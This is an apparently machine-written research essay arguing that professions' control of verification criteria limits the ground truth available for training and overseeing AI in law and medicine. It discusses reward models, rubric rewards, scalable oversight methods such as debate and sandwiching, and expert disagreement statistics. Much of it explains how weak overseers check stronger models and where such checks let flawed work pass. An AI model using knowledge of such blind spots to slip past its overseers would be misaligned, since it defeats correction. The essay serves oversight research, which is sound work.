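# How professional control of expert knowledge limits ground truth for overseeing AI

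## How AI is checked in expert work, and the argument to be tested

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers or verdicts that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A computer can supply it for a sum or a chess game, but for a contract, a diagnosis or a set of company accounts it usually comes from lawyers, doctors and accountants. These professionals often also hold the files, internal reviews and working standards that an outsider would need to check their judgments. If they don't share this material, the developer of an AI system that does legal or medical work may have no good way to tell whether the work is sound.

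A limitation-of-liability clause, which caps what one party to a contract can owe the other, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a model drafts one for a software supplier and sets the cap at the fees the customer has paid. The English is clean and the clause looks like others of its kind, but a commercial lawyer might send it back. The developer has to decide whether to reward the clause, which means adjusting the model to write more like this. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) describes such a clause from the strongest of the four models tested. It left out the exceptions (carve-outs) for fraud, breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property, and the omission made it harder to enforce. A reader who doesn't already know that the exceptions belong there won't notice that they are missing.

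In Narayanan and Singh's study, 24% of 8,869 clauses received the top grade, ready for use, and 59% fell in the two grades that run from ambiguous to potentially unenforceable. The four models tested were small and cheap, so these percentages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The grading method matters more here. Three language models applied Narayanan and Singh's nine-part scheme, and people reviewed roughly a tenth of the output. One of the three judging models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the four being tested. Narayanan and Singh grant that practitioners may reasonably disagree about what makes a clause enforceable or commercially reasonable. Even a study of clauses that merely look good had to start from somebody's account of what a good lawyer looks for.

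A lawyer who rejects the clause gives an expert verdict. The rule that a cap needs an exception for fraud is a verification criterion, a standard that a competent judge uses to tell good work from bad. A developer can buy the verdict without receiving the criterion. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes an experiment that relied largely on verdicts. Sixteen law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons between answers to 40 contract-law questions, without knowing which answers came from colleagues and which from AI, and the AI answers won 75% of the match-ups. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, wanted to know whether AI could meet "the latent professional standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments". The standard is latent because the professors could apply it without anyone writing it down. They were also judging explanations for students,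 which is quite different from judging a document that a client will sign.

### How judgments become a training signal

Some AI work can be checked without a human judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checkers that run a program against its tests, or compare a mathematical answer with the known one, and return a pass or a fail. These checkers need a correct answer to compare with. Nobody has one for the liability clause, so developers instead use a reward model, a second model that predicts how human evaluators would judge an answer.

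Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to answer questions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number instead of text. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No lawyer has to read the answers at this last step, because the reward model scores them in the lawyer's place.

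A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the choices to the numbers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over those choices. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the method ranks answers without establishing that any of them is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both drafts of the liability clause lack the fraud exception, the lawyer still picks one, and the data do not record that the exception is missing.

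Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgment from a strong language model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback consistent but biased. A good deal of judging has still moved to models because they are cheaper, and someone has to tell those models what to look for.

That is the job of a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria against which a person or a model scores an answer. By the definition that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, give, the criteria must be explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and checkable in a way that another judge could reproduce. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics directly as the training signal. In one version of their method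 a judging model marks each criterion $j$ as met ($c_j = 1$) or unmet ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weight of the met criteria as a share of the total:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their weights included 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. On the same scale, a rubric for the liability clause might check that it states the cap (essential), makes exceptions for fraud (essential), confidentiality (important) and intellectual property (important), and reads clearly (optional). The supplier's clause meets only the first and last criteria, so it scores 1.3 out of 3.7, or 0.35. If the rubric left out the three exceptions, the same clause would score a perfect 1.0.

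A rubric still depends on someone who knows the field. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker or less informed evaluators supervise AI on work they cannot judge directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In debate, one proposed method, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself. In recursive reward modelling, models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which in turn helps to train more capable ones. The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier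 laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Three uses of expert judgment

Developers and researchers use experts to train models, to test them before release, and to check whether oversight methods work. A shortage of criteria causes different problems in each case.

For training, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from Chinese law. Legal experts set out what a good legal answer requires, and compared models' answers with reference answers to see what the models got wrong. The team turned the results into rubrics for style, legal content and reasoning, scored a pool of answers with them, paired better answers with worse ones and trained reward models on the pairs. It then used the reward models to train another model without reference answers. The experts are several steps removed from this final training, and some of the steps are mechanical. The style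 score, for instance, measures how closely an answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and phrasing resemble those of real court documents.

Testing requires the same kind of criteria, but the developer has to keep some of them out of training. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. A negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing a section of the tax code that is irrelevant to the question. The team published these tasks and criteria but kept a further set private to detect models that had already seen the public questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations based on the work of professionals who had 14 years' experience on average.

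Reward models need testing too. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese to measure how often a judging model picks the answer that a human annotator confirmed as better. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, scored 86.85%, and 91.81% when it could also see a reference answer. However, the benchmark includes only pairs on which the annotator agreed with an automatic score, so it leaves out the cases where the two disagreed, which may well be the hard ones.

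Bowman and colleagues, following a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, describe a design called sandwiching, which uses experts to test whether an oversight method works. Non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do, without expert help. Experts take part only at the end, when they compare the result with what the model produces under their own supervision. A smaller gap indicates a better method. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same measure to software design. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, 100 for each of two tasks. People who could chat with an unreliable model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The results cover only four participants per task, so the trial was a demonstration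 that such experiments can be run.

The full design stipulates that the experts have all the skills they need and will make a good-faith effort. This comes close to defining a trustworthy evaluator as someone who is competent, has access to the criteria and the evidence, and has no strong reason to misreport. That is easy to assume in a question-answering experiment, but it is a bigger assumption to make about a profession whose work the AI might take over.

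If experts hold back their criteria from training, the model comes out worse, but a sound test can still expose it. If the test lacks the criteria as well, a bad model passes. And if no trustworthy expert will judge the end of a sandwiching experiment, nobody learns whether the method it tests can replace experts. In a study by Gunjal and colleagues, expert-written criteria seemed dispensable for training but were still used for testing. A medical model trained on rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers scored 35.9%, and one trained on rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. Both scores come from a test whose criteria physicians wrote.

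The amounts involved also differ a good deal. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical prompts for training, while the published test by Akyürek and colleagues has 1,100 tasks and the sandwiching trial used 100 questions per task. These are single studies, so the pattern may not hold generally, but a profession that refuses to supply thousands of criteria might still supply a hundred.

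### Professions and their jurisdictions

A profession is an occupation that claims a body of abstract knowledge and some exclusive right to apply it. Medicine, law and accountancy are the standard examples. In the study of professions, an occupation's jurisdiction is its recognised claim to control a kind of work, including who may do it and who may judge it. The right to judge bears most directly on AI oversight. Where surgeons review other surgeons' operations, an outsider who wants to know whether an operation went well has to rely on surgeons' judgment. Sociologists have several theories of how occupations win and lose such rights.

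Withholding means keeping back criteria or evidence that somebody could state. It may be a choice, or a contract or the law may require it. Tacit knowledge is a different obstacle. Experts use it but cannot fully put it into words, so a developer can't obtain it through a better contract or a subpoena.

### The argument

The claim that professional control will limit the oversight of AI rests on four premises.

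1. Oversight of expert work needs the verification criteria for that work, or a good substitute for them.
2. Professions control those criteria.
3. Professions have reason to withhold the criteria, and the power to do so.
4. In some fields no adequate substitute exists.

Therefore those fields will lack trustworthy evaluators.

The premises have to hold in the same field at the same time. The conclusion fails for a field if the profession guards its criteria closely but outsiders can learn most of what they need from an outcome measure, a later event such as a patient's survival or a company's restatement of its accounts. It also fails if no substitute exists but practitioners are willing to sell what they know. "Control" in premise 2 is ambiguous, because it can mean possession of the information or the authority to decide what counts as good work. A profession that publishes its standards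 gives up control of the information but keeps that authority.

| Claim | What would count against it | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: oversight needs the criteria or a substitute | Reward models that pick up sound professional judgment from bare verdicts | What counts as a correct answer in professional work; What a reward model learns when criteria are missing |
| Premise 2: professions control the criteria | Criteria that any outsider can read and apply, or that no expert possesses | Criteria that are withheld, unspoken or non-existent; How professions win and lose the right to judge their own work |
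| Premise 3: professions have reason and power to withhold | Practitioners who sell their criteria, or states that force disclosure | How professions win and lose the right to judge their own work; the sections on medicine, law and auditing; Whether practitioners will withhold or sell their knowledge |
| Premise 4: some fields have no adequate substitute | Outcome records or oversight methods that work without the profession's help | Oversight methods that do without the experts' criteria; the sections on medicine, law and auditing |
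| Conclusion: those fields will lack trustworthy evaluators | Competent, well-informed and disinterested evaluators in the very fields the premises pick out | Predicting which fields will lack trustworthy evaluators; What the evidence supports and what remains open |

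## What counts as a correct answer in professional work

Criteria are useful to an evaluator only if a correct answer exists. In professional work, a developer can look for one in three places.

An outcome measure depends on a later event. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram as cancer, a surgeon takes a tissue sample, and the laboratory either finds cancer or doesn't. Checking an answer against a written standard doesn't require waiting for an event. One criterion in the finance test by Akyürek and colleagues requires an answer to define a bank's liquidity ratio as its high-quality liquid assets divided by its net cash outflows over 30 days of stress, and anyone who can read the formula can check the answer against it. The developer has only an expert verdict on the supplier's liability clause, because nothing has happened yet to show that the clause is bad and no rulebook forbids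 it.

The outcome, the written standard and the judgment of a panel of experts can conflict over the same piece of work. Suppose a surgeon performs a risky heart operation exactly as the guidelines prescribe, and the patient dies. The operation met the written standard even though its outcome was bad, and a panel of surgeons might judge it either way, depending on whether they would have operated at all. A patient can also recover despite a wrong diagnosis. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports that radiologists sued over a diagnostic error defend themselves by showing that they followed the profession's procedures. In that setting, the standard counts for more than the outcome.

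A developer has to make the same choice. Rewarding survival penalises a sound operation whenever the patient dies anyway, so the developer needs many similar patients before luck averages out. Rewarding conformity avoids that noise, but the resulting model will be no better than the standard.

In law, a question can have several correct answers. Nagl (2026) explains in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that German examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even when it departs from the model solution. They may still give it fewer points if the argument is weak. A developer who compares a model's answers with a single reference answer will therefore sometimes penalize good legal work.

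Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, go further and argue that people construct all such labels, including measurements. One example is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. A model that classifies one of these as edible is marked wrong, although nobody knows whether it is. A biopsy label also depends on a choice, since somebody decides how many months after the scan a cancer still counts as missed. A biopsy is still stronger evidence than an opinion, because it can expose a mistake that a second radiologist would have repeated.

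### Five diagnostic tools in one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues watched experts choose a ground truth for themselves. From January to November 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, as the managers decided whether to adopt five AI tools that classify medical images or mark regions on them. The managers were physicians, and most still read images every day or week. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, each lasting one to two hours, and held 22 interviews.

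The managers started with the developers' accuracy figures, usually the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The bone-age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989. The mammogram tool had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than that of radiologists. But AUC is calculated using the existing labels, so a tool that reproduces wrong labels will score well. The managers therefore asked who had made the labels, and then chose colleagues to make new ones for a trial of each tool inside the hospital.

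| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | Outlines by one of four physicians, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Explore further |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Explore further |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Explore further |
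| Mammogram reading | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Mostly one radiologist's reading, with some biopsies and three-month follow-ups | Unclear |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. The brain-tumour tool's outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. To see what had gone wrong, the managers projected one of their own reference outlines. They found patchy areas in that too, and said they would have drawn it in quite different ways. One of them, whom the researchers call Vivian, accepted that the outline met the department's protocol but suspected "that just isn't a good standard". Nadia, who was assessing the bone-age tool, said of her own profession, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

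The managers changed the chest tool's label for an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal. This changed how many patients the tool would send to the front of the queue, even though the hearts were the same. The right label depended on what the hospital wanted the tool to do.

The breast tools show how hard it can be to check accuracy against outcomes. Their developers had used biopsies as ground truth, but the hospital relied on one radiologist's reading for most cases. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers had no sure way to tell which was wrong. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to recognise a missed cancer. The profession endorsed the outcome measure and didn't hide it, but collecting it was slow and expensive. The three tools that went forward did so for reasons other than proven accuracy. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor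 that Vivian thought almost anything would improve on it, and radiologists would still read every chest X-ray that the triage tool sorted.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing trials by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the result that an expert can write down, such as "malignant" or a bone age in years and months. Know-how is how the expert reaches a reliable result, for example by comparing a mammogram with earlier ones, weighing the patient's history, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. The tools learned only from know-what. In the mammogram tool's study, radiologists read the images without seeing the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted an even comparison with the AI. In practice, the profession regards skipping the earlier mammograms as malpractice.

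This study covers one hospital and reports the trial results mainly through the managers' reactions. Image classifiers from 2019 are also a poor guide to what AI can do now. But the problem with the labels doesn't depend on how good the tools were. Know-how also includes both tacit knowledge and ordinary records, such as earlier mammograms and patient histories, which a developer could add to the data if the hospital shared them.

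### How often experts agree

Where an expert verdict is the only ground truth available, a developer needs to know whether another expert would have given the same one. The simplest measure is the percentage of judgments on which two experts agree. It flatters them when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose two physicians each mark 15% of a weak model's answers as correct. If they did so at random, they would both say "wrong" on 72.25% of the answers (0.85 × 0.85) and both say "correct" on 2.25%, and so agree on 74.5% without any skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

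$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two physicians agree on 89% of the answers, kappa is 0.145 divided by 0.255, or about 0.57. If each had marked half the answers as correct, the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78. The same effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which physicians judged answers from five models. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. The gap between the two measures was largest for two models that rarely answered correctly.

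Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement about criteria separately from agreement about whether answers met them. Experts who had not written a task reviewed its criteria one by one, and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. On 101 tasks, two experts then marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.589. Part of the gap between these figures arises because kappa is corrected for chance and the raw percentage is not. If each expert marked about half the criteria as met, this kappa would correspond to raw agreement of roughly 79%, which is still well below 93.9%.

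The liability clause shows how the rest of the gap can arise. Two lawyers agree that a cap needs an exception for fraud. They then read a draft in which the cap applies "to the extent the law permits", in a country whose law doesn't permit a cap on liability for fraud. One lawyer marks the criterion as met because the exception follows from the law, and the other marks it as unmet because the draft never mentions fraud. They still agree on what a good clause needs. Approving someone else's criterion is also easier than thinking of it, so 93.9% doesn't mean that the reviewers would have written the same list. Even if a profession published all its rubrics, an outsider would still need some of its judgment to use them.

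Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, ran a larger test in China. Two groups of physicians, 90 in one and 45 in the other, applied the same criteria to answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. The groups' average macro-F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.813 for the experts in the law and finance study. This score runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the groups match on "met" and on "unmet", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. The disputed answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital.

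Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases, and an independent group scored them. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30 per case. The physicians who wrote the criteria may have asked for more than physicians normally deliver, or a list of 30 equally weighted items may include a good deal that a competent doctor would reasonably leave out. Either way, the standard physicians write down differs from what they do, and a model trained to match one would look deficient when judged by the other.

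Comparing whole documents leaves experts more room to differ. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals compared unlabelled work by people and AI systems on tasks from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison. A preference for the AI's work counted as 1, a preference for the person's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 71%, which is modest given that two graders tossing coins would average 50%. The team had also left out tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

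Agreement was also lower for stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. If this pattern holds generally, expert verdicts become less dependable as models improve, which is when developers most need them. The Chinese data don't fit the pattern neatly, since the physicians agreed about as well on GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring model, as on Grok 4.1 Fast, the lowest.

How experts are asked for their judgments also affects how well those judgments identify the better answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks, using answers at three known levels of quality. The comparisons recovered the known order with a rank correlation of about 0.91, against only 0.15 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. For individual judgments, the advantage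 was much smaller, at 67% against 54%. This counts somewhat against the premise that oversight needs experts' criteria, because the attorneys conveyed which answers were better without stating any criteria, although they conveyed only a ranking.

### Whether disagreement is the real limit

One could object to the whole argument about professional control on the basis of these figures. If experts who have the criteria in front of them still disagree this often, full disclosure wouldn't produce reliable ground truth, and withholding knowledge is a secondary problem.

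*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on this. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical AI, and part of it records whether physicians thought an answer met a given criterion. The paper analyses 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the figures imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.36.

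The physicians' disagreement doesn't appear to come mainly from a few harsh graders or badly written criteria, which suggests it has no easy fix. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% can't all be attributed to disagreement, because it includes real differences in whether answers met the criteria. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 of a percentage point. The answer's length, the criterion's wording and the medical specialty were little help in predicting which cases the physicians would dispute.

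Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty in them, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where medicine itself has no settled answer, and 28.0% of those where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of a split (the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split) were 2.55 times as high when information was missing and 1.01 times as high when medicine had no settled answer.

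This counts against the version of the objection that blames the uncertainty of medicine. Physicians can apparently agree on how to judge an answer to an open question, perhaps because they agree that a good answer admits the uncertainty. But the result doesn't show that professions cause disagreement by withholding information, because the missing information was left out of the question, as when a patient asks about a symptom without saying what medicines they take. The sorting also explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest could be inconsistency within each physician, which the data can't reveal because nobody judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

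So the objection is partly right: disagreement would limit ground truth even in a profession that disclosed everything. But a developer can do something about it that doesn't work against withholding, which is to hire more experts. Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 would mean that the grades reflected only differences between the essays. The reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. A standard formula predicts this improvement. If one grader has reliability $r$ and the graders' errors are independent, the average of $k$ graders has reliability

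$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 0.58, averaging two professors' grades would give a reliability of 0.73, and averaging five would give 0.87. Rubrics also help, although graders who share one still differ in severity and interpret its criteria differently. In a German mock exam where the graders had a model solution but no points scheme, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

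Averaging experts' grades reduces only the errors they don't share. If five radiologists all lack the earlier mammogram, or five accountants all lack the audit file, they may well agree and be wrong, and hiring a sixth who also lacks it won't help. Experts' unwillingness to grade can also keep a developer from learning how much they disagree, because measuring that requires enough of them to judge the same work.

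## Criteria that are withheld, unspoken or non-existent

A developer who asks a lawyer why she rejected a supplier's liability clause may learn very little. The lawyer may know the reason and withhold it, or she may be unable to put it into words. She may also have no reason except that such clauses usually look different. In all three cases, the developer ends up with a rubric with little detail and can't easily tell which case applies.

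A criterion or piece of evidence is withheld only if it already exists, somebody could state it or hand it over, and a choice, a contract or a law keeps it from the evaluator. Withholding doesn't require bad faith, since a doctor who keeps a patient's file confidential is withholding evidence just as a firm is when it keeps its checklist secret. It also depends on the recipient, since a hospital can give its regulator a review of a failed operation and withhold it from an AI company.

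### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). His example was that we can recognize a face among a million without being able to say how.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason, for example because someone is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge involves the human body, as in riding a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright, which a robot might use but no person could apply while riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part in the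 group's life. Collins believes people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but he sees no way at present to do so for the collective kind.

His example of a master baker shows why this matters for oversight. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. That criterion is needed to verify the work, and it is the part that is hard to explain. Similarly, any commercial lawyer can state that the cap in the liability clause needs an exception for fraud, but how low the cap can go before it becomes commercially unreasonable depends on what lawyers and their clients currently accept, which changes.

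Collins counts a kept secret as tacit knowledge, whereas the definition above counts it as withholding. His grouping makes sense because all three kinds look the same to a learner, who has to spend time with a person who knows. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, pays particular attention to the relational kind because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. It still helps developers to distinguish a secret from a skill, because the two require different action.

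An expert who doesn't think to mention a criterion falls between the two. The lawyer may leave the fraud exception out of her rubric because everyone she works with takes it for granted. She could state it, and probably will once the developer shows her a clause that lacks the exception.

### Habits with no criterion behind them

In the 1970s, Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone. Some of them used a short top lead because the designs they copied had one, without knowing that the lead's inductance affected whether the laser worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to calling this tacit knowledge, since apparently nobody knew anything about the lead and the scientists only had a successful habit.

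Professionals have habits of this sort too. A lawyer may include a paragraph because it was in the document she started from. The paragraph may protect the client in a way she has never considered, like the short lead, or it may do nothing. If she rejects drafts that lack it, she has no criterion that a developer could obtain.

Reviewers can have written criteria and still lack a shared standard. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen public sets of reviewer guidelines for scientific papers. They judged that reviewers can check only one of them, complete reporting, fairly reliably at the time of the decision. For four others, including novelty and significance, they found no reliable ground truth available at that point. There is also no fixed rule for turning the criteria into a recommendation.

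### How to tell them apart

A developer can change the practitioner's circumstances and see what happens. The table gives the result to expect if she answers honestly.

| Obstacle | Pay her more | Release her from legal duties | Ask her to judge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding by choice | She states the criterion | No change | Her verdicts fit a rule that she could state |
| Withholding under a duty | No change | She states the criterion or shares the evidence | She can judge invented cases, but not protected ones |
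| Tacit knowledge | Her stated rules stay incomplete | No change | Her verdicts are consistent and hold up against colleagues or outcomes |
| No criterion | She may make one up | No change | Her verdicts vary on repetition, or follow a feature that makes no difference |

Judging examples is the most informative of these tests because it doesn't require the expert to explain her reasoning. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025), in *The Paradox of Professional Input*, argue that professionals already pass unspoken knowledge to AI systems when they label images, correct drafts or explain why they overrode a suggestion. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* ranked legal answers well when they compared them but badly when they scored them on a rubric. This is consistent with tacit knowledge, but a clumsy rubric could also have produced the same result.

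An expert who is paid to give reasons for a judgment will supply some, whether or not they guided it. A developer can check them by giving the stated rule to a second person and having both judge new examples. If the second person's verdicts differ widely from the expert's, the rule is at best incomplete.

Consistency doesn't prove knowledge either, since a firm habit also produces consistent verdicts. To tell the two apart, the developer could show the lawyer two clauses with the same legal effect, one in the traditional wording and one in plain English. If she passes only the traditional one, she is responding to the wording. For a habit that might have a hidden use, like the short lead, the only sure test is to change it and wait for the outcome. Inconsistency is easier to detect. The pathologists who often changed their diagnosis when they saw the same breast biopsy again can't all have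 been applying a stable criterion.

All of this assumes that the lawyer is trying to help. One who wants the AI to fail could give erratic verdicts and appear to have no criterion. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem among scientific reviewers, who may be rivals of the people they judge. Where nobody can establish the right answer, deliberate distortion is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. The developer would need verdicts from other competent people with less at stake.

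### The means of withholding

Criteria can be withheld in several ways, and a different person has the power to end each one. In the simplest case, a practitioner refuses to write rubrics or grade answers, and she can end this by changing her mind, perhaps for a fee. One refusal makes little difference if thousands of colleagues know the same thing, so refusal is effective only when a profession acts together or very few people have the knowledge.

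A duty of confidentiality usually protects a client or patient, and the practitioner can't waive it for money. It applies more to the facts of a case than to the standard for judging it. A lawyer may explain that liability caps need a fraud exception, but she can't hand over the file of a client who lost money because a contract didn't have one. An AI developer can therefore learn the rule without seeing the evidence that it matters.

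Copyright protects a manual's wording but not the rules in it, so a developer may restate the rules. Licence terms can further limit what a buyer does with the material. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) used official multiple-choice questions that could not be released, so anyone who wanted to check that part of the study had to buy them from an authorised reseller.

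An associate may be glad to sell her checklist, but if her employment contract gives the firm ownership of it, the firm decides whether to sell. The firm may have its own AI product to sell, which could give it a reason to withhold the checklist.

When only licence holders may judge certain work, an outsider's verdict has no official standing, even if the criteria are in every law library. Such rules don't, strictly speaking, withhold information, but they make the other means more powerful, because nobody else may judge the work if the licence holders refuse.

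### Who graded GPT-4's bar exam

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam before they practise. In March 2023, LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed one with a score around the top 10% of candidates. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the way people graded its essays involved all the obstacles described above.

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark. In one study, GPT-4 answered 75.7% of these correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students. Six essays are worth 120 points, and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, are worth 80. A tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, who both co-wrote the study, graded the written answers. They debated each essay score and tried to be conservative. They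 also showed samples to peers, whose assessments were at least as favourable.

The two graders used a set of "good" answers by real candidates as their guide. State bars publish these answers with the warning that they are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect. The graders gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't replicate the official grading process.

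Official graders get much more guidance. Olson (2019), in *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests*, explains that they receive a detailed analysis of the issues in each essay question. At a training workshop, they also get one or two pages of guidelines, based on at least 30 real answers, for distinguishing better answers from worse ones. They are then advised to review at least 30 papers before they start grading, and graders who share a question discuss their differences until they agree.

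The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, was selling its criteria, not withholding them. NCBE's *July 2022 MEE and MPT Study Aids Now Available* (2022), published on 1 November 2022, offered the questions from the same exam with grading materials that the real graders had used. The essay package cost $15 and the package for the practical tasks $20. For $35, then, anyone could have bought a good part of the written guide more than four months before GPT-4's release, though the workshop guidelines may not have been included.

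The rest would have been harder to buy. *It's All Relative* (Gundersen, 2016) describes how graders at the workshop mark real papers and explain their marks to each other, especially when a mark is out of line with the others. According to Collins, people acquire tacit knowledge through this kind of personal contact. Colorado's graders also have written guidelines, but the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel tells them to go beyond tallying the points covered and score their overall impression of the answer.

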